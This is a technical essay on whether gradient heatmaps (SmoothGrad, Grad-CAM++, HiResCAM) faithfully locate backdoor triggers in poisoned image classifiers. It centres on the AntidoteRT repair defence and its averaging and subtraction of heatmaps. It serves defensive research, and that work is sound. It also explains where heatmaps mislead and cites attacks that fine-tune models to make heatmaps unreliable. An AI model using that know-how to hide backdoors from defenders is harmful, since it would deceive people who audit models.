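The SmoothGrad paper compared heatmaps by eye for a random sample of 200 images. It found the smoothed heatmaps consistently more coherent than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, particularly when the object had a uniform background. But a coherent heatmap may still highlight the wrong pixels. The test by Yang and colleagues is better evidence because they knew where the trigger was. In that test, SmoothGrad was among the best methods for finding the trigger's pixels.

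The noise that SmoothGrad adds can push pixel values outside the valid range, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise remaining in the heatmap to this, up to 12.62% by its own measure. White triggers are an extreme case, because half of the noisy values at a pure white pixel are brighter than white. The added noise could also disable the trigger. When Li and colleagues darkened their trigger's grey pixels, the attack weakened sharply, and noise darkens some pixels in every copy. If the model no longer assigns a copy to the target class, that copy's gradients describe a prediction the backdoor didn't cause. A defender should therefore check the predicted class of each copy before including it in the average.

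*Smooth Grad-CAM++* (Omeiza, Speakman and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to Grad-CAM++. It makes noisy copies as before, but for each copy it computes the first, second and third derivatives at every position of the last feature maps, not at the pixels. It averages each derivative over the copies and uses the averages in the formula for the position weights. To get a feature map's weight, it multiplies each position weight by the positive part of the averaged first derivative at that position, then sums the products. It then combines the feature maps and applies a ReLU, as in Grad-CAM++.

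The evidence for this combination is limited. Omeiza and colleagues show a few images from a VGG-16, with five noisy copies of each, and report that the new heatmaps cover more of a water bird's legs and more of a dog. A heatmap can cover more of an object without being less noisy, and averaging five copies would reduce independent noise only to about 45% of its original size.

Their printed formula also has the averaged first derivative in the numerator of the position weight, where Grad-CAM++ has the second. This is probably a slip, but it would matter to anyone who implemented it. With a single copy and $g$ as the gradient of the class score, each position with a positive gradient would add

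$$\frac{1}{2+g\,\Sigma A}$$

to the map weight, up to a common factor. For small $g$ this is about 1/2 regardless of the gradient. A feature map with many tiny positive gradients would then outweigh one with a few large ones.

Even with the correct formula, smoothing the derivatives has no effect in a network with global average pooling and a linear output. The gradient of the class score is the same for every noisy copy of the image, so averaging doesn't change it. Noise can still affect the heatmap through the feature maps, but Omeiza and colleagues average only the derivatives. Averaging the finished heatmaps of the noisy copies would account for changes in both the derivatives and the feature maps.

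In networks with dense layers, noise is probably a smaller problem for Grad-CAM++ than for pixel gradients. A gradient jumps when a ReLU between it and the class score switches on or off. In VGG-16, only two layers of ReLUs lie between the last feature maps and the score, compared with fifteen between the pixels and the score. But someone can also alter an image deliberately to change its heatmap. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, who did this with imperceptible changes that left the predicted class the same.

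Smoothing does not help with specificity. As a rough model, write the heat at one position of noisy copy $r$ as

$$H_r = T + C + N_r,$$

where $T$ comes from the trigger, $C$ from the rest of the scene and $N_r$ from the noise. Averaging over the copies shrinks the noise term, but it leaves $T + C$ as it was, because every copy shows the same sign with the same border. To separate $T$ from $C$, the scene has to change, which is the reason for averaging over different images.

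A defender with only one image can still compare the heatmaps of different classes. For photographs with two objects, Smilkov and colleagues rescaled the two classes' heatmaps to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other. On a poisoned sign, subtracting the true class's heatmap from the target class's would remove the heat they share. But the defender would have to guess the true class, and heat from any features of the sign that favour only the target class would remain.

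### One weight for a whole feature map

Unfaithfulness has a simple cause. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ multiply an entire feature map by one number, although the network may treat its positions differently.

Suppose a feature map has only two cells, both with activation 2, and the gradient of the class score is +1 at the first cell and −1 at the second. The first cell raises the score and the second lowers it by the same amount.

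| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | +1 | −1 |
| Heat, Grad-CAM | 0 | 0 |
| Heat, Grad-CAM++ | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Activation × gradient | +2 | −2 |

Grad-CAM averages the gradients, which gives zero, so its heatmap is blank. Grad-CAM++ sets the negative gradient to zero and gives the positive one a position weight of $1/(2+1\cdot 4) = 1/6$, since the activations sum to 4. The map weight is also 1/6, and multiplying it by the activation gives 1/3 in both cells. So Grad-CAM++ highlights the cell that lowers the score as brightly as the cell that raises it. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives the right answer.

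A position-dependent backdoor could easily produce this pattern. Suppose a feature map responds to white patches anywhere in the image, but the network has learned that only a white patch at the bottom right indicates the target class. The gradient would be positive at the bottom right and either negative or close to zero elsewhere. If the image also has a patch of white sky, Grad-CAM++ would highlight the sky along with the trigger.

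Whether this can happen at the last convolutional layer depends on what follows it. Many older and smaller networks flatten the feature maps into one list and feed it to a dense layer, which has a separate weight for every position. Gradients can then differ within a feature map, as in the example. The GTSRB classifier of Usman and colleagues has six convolutional and two dense layers. If it flattens its feature maps, as such networks usually do, its heatmaps can have this error. A standard ResNet avoids it by using global average pooling and a linear output, which give every position in a map the same gradient.

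Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, turn the last row of the table into a method. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and adds up the products over all feature maps:

$$L_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}.$$

A ReLU and rescaling follow, as in Grad-CAM. For a network with a single dense layer after the last feature maps, Draelos and Carin prove that this heatmap shows exactly which positions raised the class score. The proof is short. The score of such a network is

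$$S^c = \sum_{k,i,j} w^k_{ij}A^k_{ij} + b,$$

where $w^k_{ij}$ is the weight for one position of one feature map and $b$ is a constant. The gradient at that position is $w^k_{ij}$, so the products in HiResCAM are the terms of this sum. Before the ReLU, the heat at all positions adds up to the class score minus $b$.

In a network with global average pooling and one dense layer, HiResCAM provably gives the same heatmap at the last convolutional layer as CAM and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ can differ even in this case because it discards negative gradients.

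HiResCAM has no such guarantee when several dense layers follow the convolutional layers. A ReLU between the dense layers can stop small changes in an activation from affecting the score. HiResCAM, like plain gradients, then gives that activation no heat, even if removing it entirely would change the score.

Draelos and Carin measured the distance between Grad-CAM's heatmap and the positions that contributed to the score. They modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to end in one dense layer without global average pooling, and trained them on PASCAL VOC 2012. Across the 20 classes, the mean distance per class ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 for Grad-CAM and was always zero for HiResCAM. The zero follows from the proof, so the experiment only measures how much the two methods differ.

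People may well prefer the less accurate heatmap. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of heatmaps from Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, and for most classes the workers judged Grad-CAM's to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's heatmaps also overlapped better with the objects' outlines, with a mean IoU of 0.318 on the ResNet against 0.291 for HiResCAM. But in chest scans, Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the heart and body wall for lung abnormalities, where HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

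### Heat where the network cannot see

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested several CAM methods on a network that could not use the bottom of the image. A correct heatmap would have no heat there, so the test doesn't depend on anyone's judgment about which parts of a photograph should matter.

The network was a VGG-16 with the last pooling layer removed, which left 14 × 14 feature maps. A mask permanently set the first dense layer's weights for the bottom nine rows of these maps to zero. Information from the lower part of the image can still reach the remaining five rows, because their receptive fields extend downwards, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, have no influence on the output. The network still worked reasonably well on ImageNet, ranking the correct class in its top five for 87.0% of the validation images, against 90.4% without the mask.

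Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of 100 test images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the invisible part. For one set they joined strips from two ImageNet photographs, and for the other they used an image generator. They scored each heatmap $H$ by

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert H_{\text{unseen}}\rVert_2}{\lVert H\rVert_2},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared values. The score is 0 if there is no heat in the invisible part. A completely uniform heatmap would score about 0.49.

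| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 |
| Score-CAM | 0.199 | 0.185 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.210 | 0.208 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.227 | 0.216 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| Opti-CAM | 0.327 | 0.320 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.517 | 0.558 |

Grad-CAM++ did worse than Grad-CAM on both sets, as one would expect from a method with no negative map weights. If a feature map has a positive gradient anywhere in the visible part, Grad-CAM++ gives that map a positive weight. Every active cell in the map then gains heat, including cells the network does not use.

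AntidoteRT's poisoned images have a white square at the bottom right. If someone stamped the same square on an image for the masked network, it could lie entirely in the part of the image that the network cannot see. Grad-CAM++ might still highlight the square, even though the network would have no backdoor that responds to it.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result for a simpler, untrained network. It has one convolutional layer, max pooling and a linear layer that ignores the lower half of the feature maps. For random Gaussian weights with standard deviation $\tau$, the expected Grad-CAM heat at any position is at least

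$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert_2.$$

Here $V$ is the number of filters, $h\times w$ and $h'\times w'$ are the sizes of the feature maps before and after pooling, and $m$ is the patch of pixels under the position. With more than 20 filters, the bound is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, whether or not the network can use that patch. The bound also rises with the patch's brightness, so it is highest for a white square.

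The theorem is weaker than it sounds because the positive average comes from the ReLU. Before the ReLU, the heat at an invisible position of this random network is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU removes the negative half. The experiment with the trained network is better evidence, but its mask artificially sets whole blocks of weights to exactly zero. Ordinary training rarely does this, so the effect in a real backdoored network could be smaller.

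An attacker could also widen the gap between the heatmap and the model's behavior. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite Heo, Joo and Moon, who fine-tuned a model specifically to make its Grad-CAM heatmaps unreliable. An attacker who controls the whole training process could try this while planting a backdoor, but it would be harder for one who can only add poisoned images to the training data.

HiResCAM's perfect score also needs qualifying, because its enlarged heatmaps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, while only the bottom 24% could not affect the network's output. A trigger between those two boundaries could change the output, yet the heatmap would be blank where the trigger is. HiResCAM is correct for the cells of the feature maps, and the error comes from enlarging that grid to the size of the image.

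### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a user who sees only the attribution can tell how the model responds when one feature changes. They frame this as a choice between two hypotheses, for instance that the output stays the same when a pixel gets slightly brighter, or that it rises. Let the true negative rate be the user's lowest chance of being right over all models for which the first hypothesis holds, and the true positive rate the lowest chance over all models for which the second holds. For every complete and linear attribution method, their main theorem states that

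$$\text{true negative rate} + \text{true positive rate} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin already achieves 1, since both rates are then 1/2.

The theorem assumes, first, that the pixel can vary within an interval around its current value, and that the baseline includes values in that interval but outside the narrower range the user asks about. Second, it assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in either of the two ways near the image and are piecewise linear further away. Large enough ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption.

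A model with a single input pixel illustrates the proof. If the pixel's value is 0.5 and the baseline is 0, completeness fixes the attribution as $f(0.5) - f(0)$. Two models can both output 0.3 at 0 and at 0.5, even if one's output is rising at 0.5 and the other's is falling. The attribution is zero for both, so the user can't tell from it which model they have. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two behaviours near the image, and extend the result to groups of features.

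Grad-CAM++ meets neither condition, as the two-cell example shows, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Suppose the score is the first activation minus the second, which is 0 both in this example and when both activations are zero. With zero activations as the baseline, a complete attribution would have to sum to 0, but the heat from Grad-CAM++ sums to 2/3. Linearity would require the second cell to get the same heat it would get alone. Alone, it has a negative gradient and gets no heat, but next to the first cell it gets 1/3.

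Bilodeau and colleagues also tested three methods that the theorem doesn't cover: plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME. They trained ten networks on each of three image datasets, took 20 test images and a sample of pixels, and changed each pixel by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether the attribution predicted which way the output would move, or whether the output was sensitive to the pixel at all. On tables of data, these three methods sometimes did much better than chance. On images, all the methods were close to random guessing.

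The image result may have little bearing on triggers, since one pixel of a photograph rarely matters much and a trigger changes many pixels together. But correlated features can cause other problems. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents functions that no attribution to single features can represent, even though they have just one group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for attributions to groups. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The pixels of a fixed trigger always appear together in the training images, so they are about as correlated as features can be. Scoring the trigger as one region would at least avoid having to divide credit among its pixels.

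### Testing the region that a heatmap suggests

A defender can use a heatmap without trusting it, by replacing the pixels in the region it highlights and running the model again. If the output changes from the target class to the true class, the region matters on this image, even if the heatmap was a poor explanation.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test, but without a heatmap to narrow the search it can be very expensive. They consider a model whose output can change by at most $L$ times the change in the input. To find out whether moving one feature by up to $\delta$ can change the output by $\varepsilon$, they try $n$ random values. The test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

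$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n.$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five runs of the model give a probability of 92%. For ten pixels that may act together, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 runs to exceed 90%, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. This kind of search would be infeasible for the 400 pixels of a 20 × 20 trigger.

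These are worst-case guarantees, and a defender looking for a patch can do far better by replacing whole regions. A 7 × 7 grid has only 49 cells, so replacing them one at a time in random order takes at most 49 runs. A heatmap that ranks the right cell near the top cuts this to a few. If the heatmap is noisy or unfaithful, the defender needs more runs but doesn't have to accept a wrong answer. A trigger that spans several cells is harder to find, because replacing any one of them may not stop the backdoor.

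If covering the highlighted region doesn't change the output, that is weak evidence that there is no trigger, because the heatmap may have highlighted the wrong place. Grad-CAM's heatmaps usually did so on the convolutional networks of Subramanya and colleagues. A change in the output can also be misleading. For example, covering the red border of a genuine "watch for children" sign may change the output because the border is real evidence for that class.

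Replacing pixels therefore guards better against noisy or unfaithful heatmaps than against heatmaps that hold for only one image. It shows that a region matters in the image tested, but the defender has to repeat the test on other images to learn whether the same region matters there.

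## Averaging and subtracting heatmaps across images

A fixed trigger sits at the same place in every poisoned image, while the rest of the scene changes. AntidoteRT, a repair system built by Usman and colleagues, uses this by combining the Grad-CAM++ heatmaps of many images into one mask. It then covers those pixels in new images that it identifies as poisoned. It needs both clean and poisoned images with known true labels. A defender might have these after an attack is discovered, for example from a collection of misread traffic signs.

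### Sorting the misclassified images

AntidoteRT runs the model on the labelled images and records the values of the neurons in the last dense layer. It then trains a decision tree on these values to distinguish correctly classified images from misclassified ones. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether neuron 7's value is above 0.4, and each sequence of results leads to a prediction.

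Each path through the tree gives a rule. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe the tool that extracts these rules for AntidoteRT. They write a rule as

$$\sigma(F_l(x)) \Rightarrow P(F(x)),$$

where $F_l(x)$ stands for the neuron values at layer $l$ for image $x$, and $P$ is a property of the model's output, such as being wrong. The pattern $\sigma$ is a list of conditions that must all hold, for example "neuron 3 is at least 2.1 and neuron 7 is at most 0.4".

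The tool keeps only paths that end in a pure leaf, where all the training images have the same outcome. Every rule is therefore right on all the training images that satisfy it, but it can be wrong on new ones. Gopinath and colleagues extracted rules for a model trained on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. One rule, for correctly classified fives, covered 4,332 training images. It was right on every test image that satisfied it and covered 78% of the relevant ones. Another rule, for misclassified images, covered only 54 training images. It was right on 80% of the test images that satisfied it and covered 30% of the model's mistakes.

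These were ordinary mistakes with many causes. Poisoned images should be easier to cover with a few rules, because the trigger pushes them all towards the target class in a similar way.

The misclassified images that satisfy the same rule form a group, and each group gets its own average heatmap. This helps if a model has more than one backdoor. Suppose half of the poisoned images have a trigger at the top left and half have one at the bottom right. Averaging them all would halve the heat from each trigger, while a separate average for each trigger would preserve it. But the rules can separate the images by trigger only if the two triggers produce different values in the last dense layer. Two triggers for the same target class may not, because neurons so close to the output mostly reflect the class. Splitting the images also leaves fewer for each average.

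### From heatmaps to a mask

Let $G$ be a group of misclassified images, $C$ the correctly classified images and $H_x(p)$ the heat at position $p$ of image $x$. The average heatmap of the group is

$$\bar{H}_G(p) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x\in G} H_x(p),$$

and $\bar{H}_C$ is the corresponding average for the correctly classified images. AntidoteRT normalises each average so that its values add up to 1, then subtracts:

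$$D(p) = \frac{\bar{H}_G(p)}{\sum_q \bar{H}_G(q)} - \frac{\bar{H}_C(p)}{\sum_q \bar{H}_C(q)}.$$

A positive value in the difference heatmap $D$ means the position has a larger share of the total heat in the misclassified group than in the correctly classified one. Without the normalisation, $D$ could be positive almost everywhere if the misclassified group's heatmaps were generally hotter.

Before the model goes into use, AntidoteRT carries out these steps:

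1. Extract rules from the labelled images, and group the misclassified images by rule.
2. Compute a Grad-CAM++ heatmap for every image.
3. Average the heatmaps of each group and of the correctly classified images.
4. Normalise the averages and subtract.
5. Keep the few per cent of pixels with the highest differences as the mask for that rule.

The system checks each new image against the rules. If the image satisfies a rule for misclassified images, the system resets the pixels in that rule's mask to a neutral colour and runs the model again. This takes two forward passes and no new heatmap. Because each rule has one mask, the system resets the same pixels in every image that satisfies the rule, wherever the trigger is.

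### A four-cell example

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with invented heatmaps of only four cells. Three poisoned images all have the trigger in cell 4.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned image 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Poisoned image 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Poisoned image 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Poisoned average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
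| Poisoned average, normalised | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Clean average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Clean average, normalised | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Difference | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.07 | +0.26 |

A defender who saw only the first poisoned image would cover cell 1, the hottest cell, and leave the trigger in place. Something in that scene made cell 1 hot, but the other two images have little heat there, so averaging reduces its heat from 0.8 to 0.4. Cell 4 stays at 0.7 because the trigger is there in all three images.

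Averaging alone finds the trigger in this example, but subtraction is needed when both groups share a hot region. Suppose every image, clean or poisoned, also has a strong feature in cell 1 that adds 0.4 to the heat there. The poisoned average is now (0.8, 0.3, 0.3, 0.7), so cell 1 is hottest again, and more images wouldn't change this. The clean average is (1.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3). After normalisation and subtraction, the differences are about −0.04, −0.11, −0.07 and +0.21, so cell 4 stands out.

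Averaging removes content that varies within a group, and subtraction removes content common to both groups. Both keep content that the misclassified images share with one another but not with the correctly classified ones. That content includes the trigger and possibly other things.

The number of images to average depends on how much the heat varies between them. Suppose the trigger adds 0.4 to one cell of a 7 × 7 grid, and the heat in each cell has a standard deviation of 0.3 across images. If the cells vary independently and roughly normally, the highest of the other 48 cells will typically be about 2.2 standard deviations above its mean. For a single image that is 0.67, which would hide the trigger. It falls to 0.39 with three images, about level with the trigger, and to 0.12 with 30. These figures assume that the average for clean images includes enough images to make its own noise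 negligible. They are only a rough guide, because neighbouring cells in real heatmaps vary together.

### The parallel with finding bugs in software

Usman and colleagues compare their method to fault localisation, a way of finding bugs in software from passing and failing tests. A fault-localisation tool records which lines of the program each test runs. Lines that run mostly in failing tests are suspicious. One simple score for a line $s$ is

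$$\frac{\text{failing tests that run } s}{\text{all failing tests}} - \frac{\text{passing tests that run } s}{\text{all passing tests}}.$$

With five failing and ten passing tests, the scores might look like this:

| | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line A | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Line B | 2 of 5 | 4 of 10 | 0 |
| Line C | 5 of 5 | 1 of 10 | 0.9 |

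Line A runs in every failing test, so someone who looked only at the failures would suspect it as much as line C. But line A also runs in passing tests, which rules it out. In AntidoteRT, images stand in for tests, pixels for lines, and misclassifications for failures.

*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same tool in a similar way to detect ordinary errors. It extracts rules for correct and incorrect outputs at every layer, then takes a vote across the layers to decide whether to trust the model's answer to a new input. This resembles AntidoteRT's detection step, but it has no counterpart to AntidoteRT's masks because it doesn't locate anything in the image.

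The comparison with software is imperfect because a tool can record exactly which lines a test ran, whereas heat is an estimate. Grad-CAM++ can assign heat to parts of the image that the network does not use. Subtraction removes these errors if they occur equally in both groups, but not if they appear only when the model outputs the target class.

Normalisation also makes each cell's value depend on the heat in every other cell, whereas line C's score stays the same if line B runs more often. Extra heat in one cell lowers the share of all the others, so a very hot trigger can push the rest of the difference heatmap below zero even if the rest of the scene has as much heat as before.

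### How many poisoned images it repaired

Usman and colleagues tested AntidoteRT on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with BadNets-style patch triggers. They had a pool of poisoned images for each dataset and varied how much of it the system could use. The figures are the share of poisoned images that the model classified correctly after masking:

| Dataset | With 1% of the poisoned pool | With 25% of the poisoned pool |
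|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30.99% | 85.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.81% | 62.25% |
| GTSRB | 70.64% | 93.54% |

The GTSRB result with 25% of the pool is close to the best one could expect, since the model classifies only 96.29% of clean images correctly. The masks evidently removed the trigger from most images without hiding too much of the sign.

CIFAR-10 images are harder to repair this way because the object often fills the frame, so a mask may cover part of it along with the trigger. MNIST digits have a black background, so resetting a trigger there to zero restores the original pixels exactly. If the trigger was on the background, most of the remaining MNIST failures probably come from poisoned images that satisfied no rule, or from masks that missed part of the trigger.

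The baselines are *Neural Cleanse* and STRIP. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger from the model, then uses it to filter inputs, remove neurons or retrain the model to ignore the trigger. STRIP blends an incoming image with others and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable. It detects poisoned images but doesn't repair them, so only Neural Cleanse is a baseline for the repair rates.

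Usman and colleagues conclude that AntidoteRT outperforms both, but Neural Cleanse did better in at least one test, on MNIST, when they gave it the true trigger instead of having it reconstruct one. Its score was 90.29% according to their table and 86.83% according to their text, either of which is higher than AntidoteRT's 85.76%.

Giving Neural Cleanse the true trigger is fairer than it may look, even though a defender normally doesn't have it. The defender in AntidoteRT's setting already has labelled poisoned images and could copy an opaque white square from one of them. AntidoteRT does keep one practical advantage. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it can protect a model that nobody can retrain.

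Masking repaired only 4.6% of images attacked with DFST, which changes the style of the whole image and so has no fixed place to cover. AntidoteRT's other form of repair, pattern-based correction, doesn't alter the image and instead uses the rules to guess the right label. It repaired about 20% (20.62% in the table, 20.26% in the text), which is still poor but suggests that the dense layer kept some information about the true class that masking couldn't recover.

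### Did averaging make the difference?

The argument for averaging is that one image's heatmap may overfit to that image. The repair rates support this only indirectly, because Usman and colleagues do not report how much their masks overlap the true triggers or the repair rate with masks from single heatmaps. As with the recovering rate, a mask can restore the right class without matching the trigger's outline.

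Averaging may be only part of the reason the repair rate improves when 25% of the pool is used instead of 1%. With 25 times as many images, the noise in an average should fall to about a fifth, but the same images also train the decision tree, so the rules improve as well. An image counts as repaired only if a rule flags it, the mask covers enough of the trigger and the model then recognises what is left. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, the repair rate would be 86%, about the figure for MNIST. The 31% rate with 1% of the pool could come from noisy masks, from rules that missed most of the poisoned images, or from both.

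To separate these effects, a tester could flag the same poisoned images in every condition, cover the same number of pixels and change only how the mask is made:

| Mask from | Averages the poisoned heatmaps? | Subtracts the clean average? |
|---|---|---|
| The image's own heatmap | No | No |
| The image's own heatmap minus the clean average | No | Yes |
| The group's average heatmap | Yes | No |
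| The difference heatmap | Yes | Yes |

The approach in the second row might work better than expected. In the four-cell example, normalising the first poisoned image's heatmap and subtracting the clean average gives +0.20, −0.24, −0.19 and +0.23, so cell 4 scores slightly higher than cell 1. If this worked on real images, a defender would need a large set of clean images but only one poisoned image.

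Single heatmaps also work better than the overfitting argument suggests. Lin and colleagues often undid the attack on a ResNet-50 with a box drawn from one heatmap. Februus, a defence from 2020, works entirely on single images. According to Abbasi and colleagues, it extracts a suspected trigger region from one heatmap and fills it in with plausible content before the model classifies the image. Usman and colleagues did not include Februus among their baselines.

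A defender with these data could also do without heatmaps. If the trigger is an opaque white square in a fixed place, its pixels have the value 255 in every poisoned image. Suppose the same pixels in clean images average 100, with a standard deviation of 60. The average over 25 clean images would then have a standard deviation of only about 12, so subtracting the average clean image from the average poisoned image would reveal the square without running the model. Heatmaps could have an advantage when the trigger is faint, or when the poisoned images share another visible feature that doesn't affect the model, but using a white square as the trigger doesn't test either case.

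Another method is to search for the mask directly. The defender knows the true labels of the poisoned images, so they can cover one region at a time, count how often the network then predicts the correct class, and choose the mask that gives the most correct predictions. A 32 × 32 image has 64 non-overlapping blocks of 4 × 4 pixels. Testing each block on 100 poisoned images takes 6,400 runs of a small network, which is not much work for a search done once in advance. Overlapping or larger blocks would help with a trigger that spans several blocks.

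### When the two groups also differ in class

The misclassified and correctly classified images may differ in more than the trigger. In the traffic-sign example, the model assigns all the poisoned images to class 28, so their heatmaps show evidence for "watch for children". The correctly classified images belong to many classes, so their heatmaps show evidence for speed limits, arrows and so on. Some of the difference between the average heatmaps will therefore come from the classes rather than the trigger.

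For example, the red border of a triangular warning sign is genuine evidence for class 28. If the correctly classified images mostly show round signs, their average heatmap has little heat where the corners of a triangle would be, so subtraction would leave those corners in the difference heatmap along with the white square.

*Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this effect with Grad-CAM heatmaps of the same images for both the true class and the target class. In a network without a backdoor, the heatmaps for the two classes differed clearly, while adding the trigger made very little difference. Subtracting one class's heatmap from the other's would therefore leave a pattern even in a network that had never learned the trigger. In the backdoored network, the target-class heatmap of a triggered image highlighted the trigger. These are only examples,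 so they show that the choice of class can matter but not how often it would mislead AntidoteRT.

One remedy would be to draw every heatmap for the target class, including those of clean images from other classes. But the clean images in the same example had little heat for either class in the backdoored network. An almost blank average of (0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0) when normalised to sum to 1, so the defender would subtract noise as if it were a strong pattern.

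Alternatively, the defender could use only correctly classified images of the target class as the clean group. All the heatmaps then explain the same prediction, but the two groups contain different objects. For instance, real "watch for children" signs have figures in the middle, while the poisoned signs have something else there. The difference heatmap would probably be negative over the figures and positive over the trigger. The negative values are harmless if the trigger is in a corner, but they could hide a trigger in the middle of the sign.

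The clean group could also match the poisoned group in its true classes, with the same number of round signs and the same number of triangular signs. That would balance the objects but not the predicted classes. No choice of clean images balances both, because a successful trigger makes the model predict a different class for the same object.

### A difference heatmap always selects something

Both normalised averages add up to 1, so the differences must add up to 0:

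$$\sum_p D(p) = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

Unless the two normalised averages are identical, their difference is positive somewhere, whether or not there is a trigger. Suppose the clean average is again (0.30, 0.30, 0.25, 0.15), and another group of clean images averages (0.25, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20). The difference is −0.05 in cell 1, +0.05 in cell 4 and 0 elsewhere. A rule that keeps the highest cell would choose cell 4, as it did with the real trigger. Only the size of the difference, 0.05 instead of 0.26, suggests that there is no trigger, and a rule that keeps a fixed percentage of pixels ignores that size.

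AntidoteRT's detection step limits the damage because the system covers pixels only in images that satisfy a rule for misclassified images. A clean image that satisfies such a rule by accident still has some pixels covered, but if they are in a corner, the model will probably recognise the object anyway. The problem is worse for a defender who uses the difference heatmap to check whether the model has a backdoor.

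Shuffling the images would show how large a difference can arise by chance. The defender puts both groups together, draws a random group of the same size as the misclassified one, and computes the largest difference again. If the real value exceeds those from 99 random draws, chance alone would produce such a result about 1 time in 100. However, two groups that differ in class but not in any trigger could also easily pass this test.

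Pasting the selected region into other images is a better test of its effect. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) copies part of a suspicious image and pastes it into different clean images at the same position. If the pasted part contains a trigger, the network should assign all of these images to the target class. Ordinary content from the same position is much less likely to do this. In the paper's simplest example, the trigger is one black pixel at the lower right, and pasting the corner that contains it makes the network output the digit 0 for every image.

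For the traffic-sign classifier, a defender could paste the region from the difference heatmap into clean signs of many classes. The white square should make the classifier label most of them as class 28. The corners of a red triangle probably would not, even if they were hot in the poisoned group's heatmap. SentiNet, another defence from 2020 that Abbasi and colleagues describe, performs this test on salient regions from a single image, so it needs only one heatmap to find a region but many images to check it.

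### The conference version and later methods

Usman and colleagues published a later version of their work, *Rule-Based Runtime Mitigation Against Poison Attacks on Neural Networks*, at RV 2022, a conference on runtime verification. This version presents pattern-based and input-based correction as alternatives. The input-based method locates the trigger and resets it to a neutral colour. Poisoned images are now optional, because the system can extract its rules from clean images alone if their true labels are known.

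This makes detection much more practical, since few defenders have labelled examples of an attack they haven't yet noticed. They can derive rules for incorrect outputs from the model's ordinary mistakes on clean images, and rules for guessing the right label from its correct answers. Localisation gains less because, without poisoned images, the misclassified group contains only ordinary errors, and there is no reason to expect their average heatmap to highlight a trigger. The system could still collect images it flags during use and average their heatmaps later, without needing their true labels, but the first poisoned images to arrive would get no useful mask.

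In their 2025 summary of AntidoteRT, Gopinath and colleagues mentioned only its use of rules to detect poisoned images and guess their labels. They may have left out the heatmaps because their own tool does not produce them. Some later defences compare images without heatmaps.

TRIM, the system in *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), passes on what a trigger looks like instead of where it is. It divides an image into regions with a segmentation model, ignores the largest ones, and fills in each remaining region separately. If the prediction changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious and stores a list of numbers that describes its appearance. For a region $z_i$ in a later image, it computes the similarity to each stored region $z_j$,

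$$\kappa(z_i,z_j) = \exp\!\big(-\gamma\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert_2^2\big),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Above 0.9, the system can reuse its earlier verdict without testing the region again. It needs no labelled poisoned images and no access to the network's gradients. But an early mistake can also carry over. If TRIM once marks a genuine red border as suspicious because covering it changed the prediction, it may remove similar borders from later signs.

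Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, keep the averaging and subtraction but apply them to the network's internal activations. With $h_\ell(x)$ for the activations after layer $\ell$, they estimate the trigger's effect by subtracting the average for clean images from the average for poisoned ones:

$$\hat{b}_\ell = \frac{1}{N_p}\sum_{j=1}^{N_p} h_\ell(x_j^{\text{pois}}) - \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c} h_\ell(x_i^{\text{clean}}).$$

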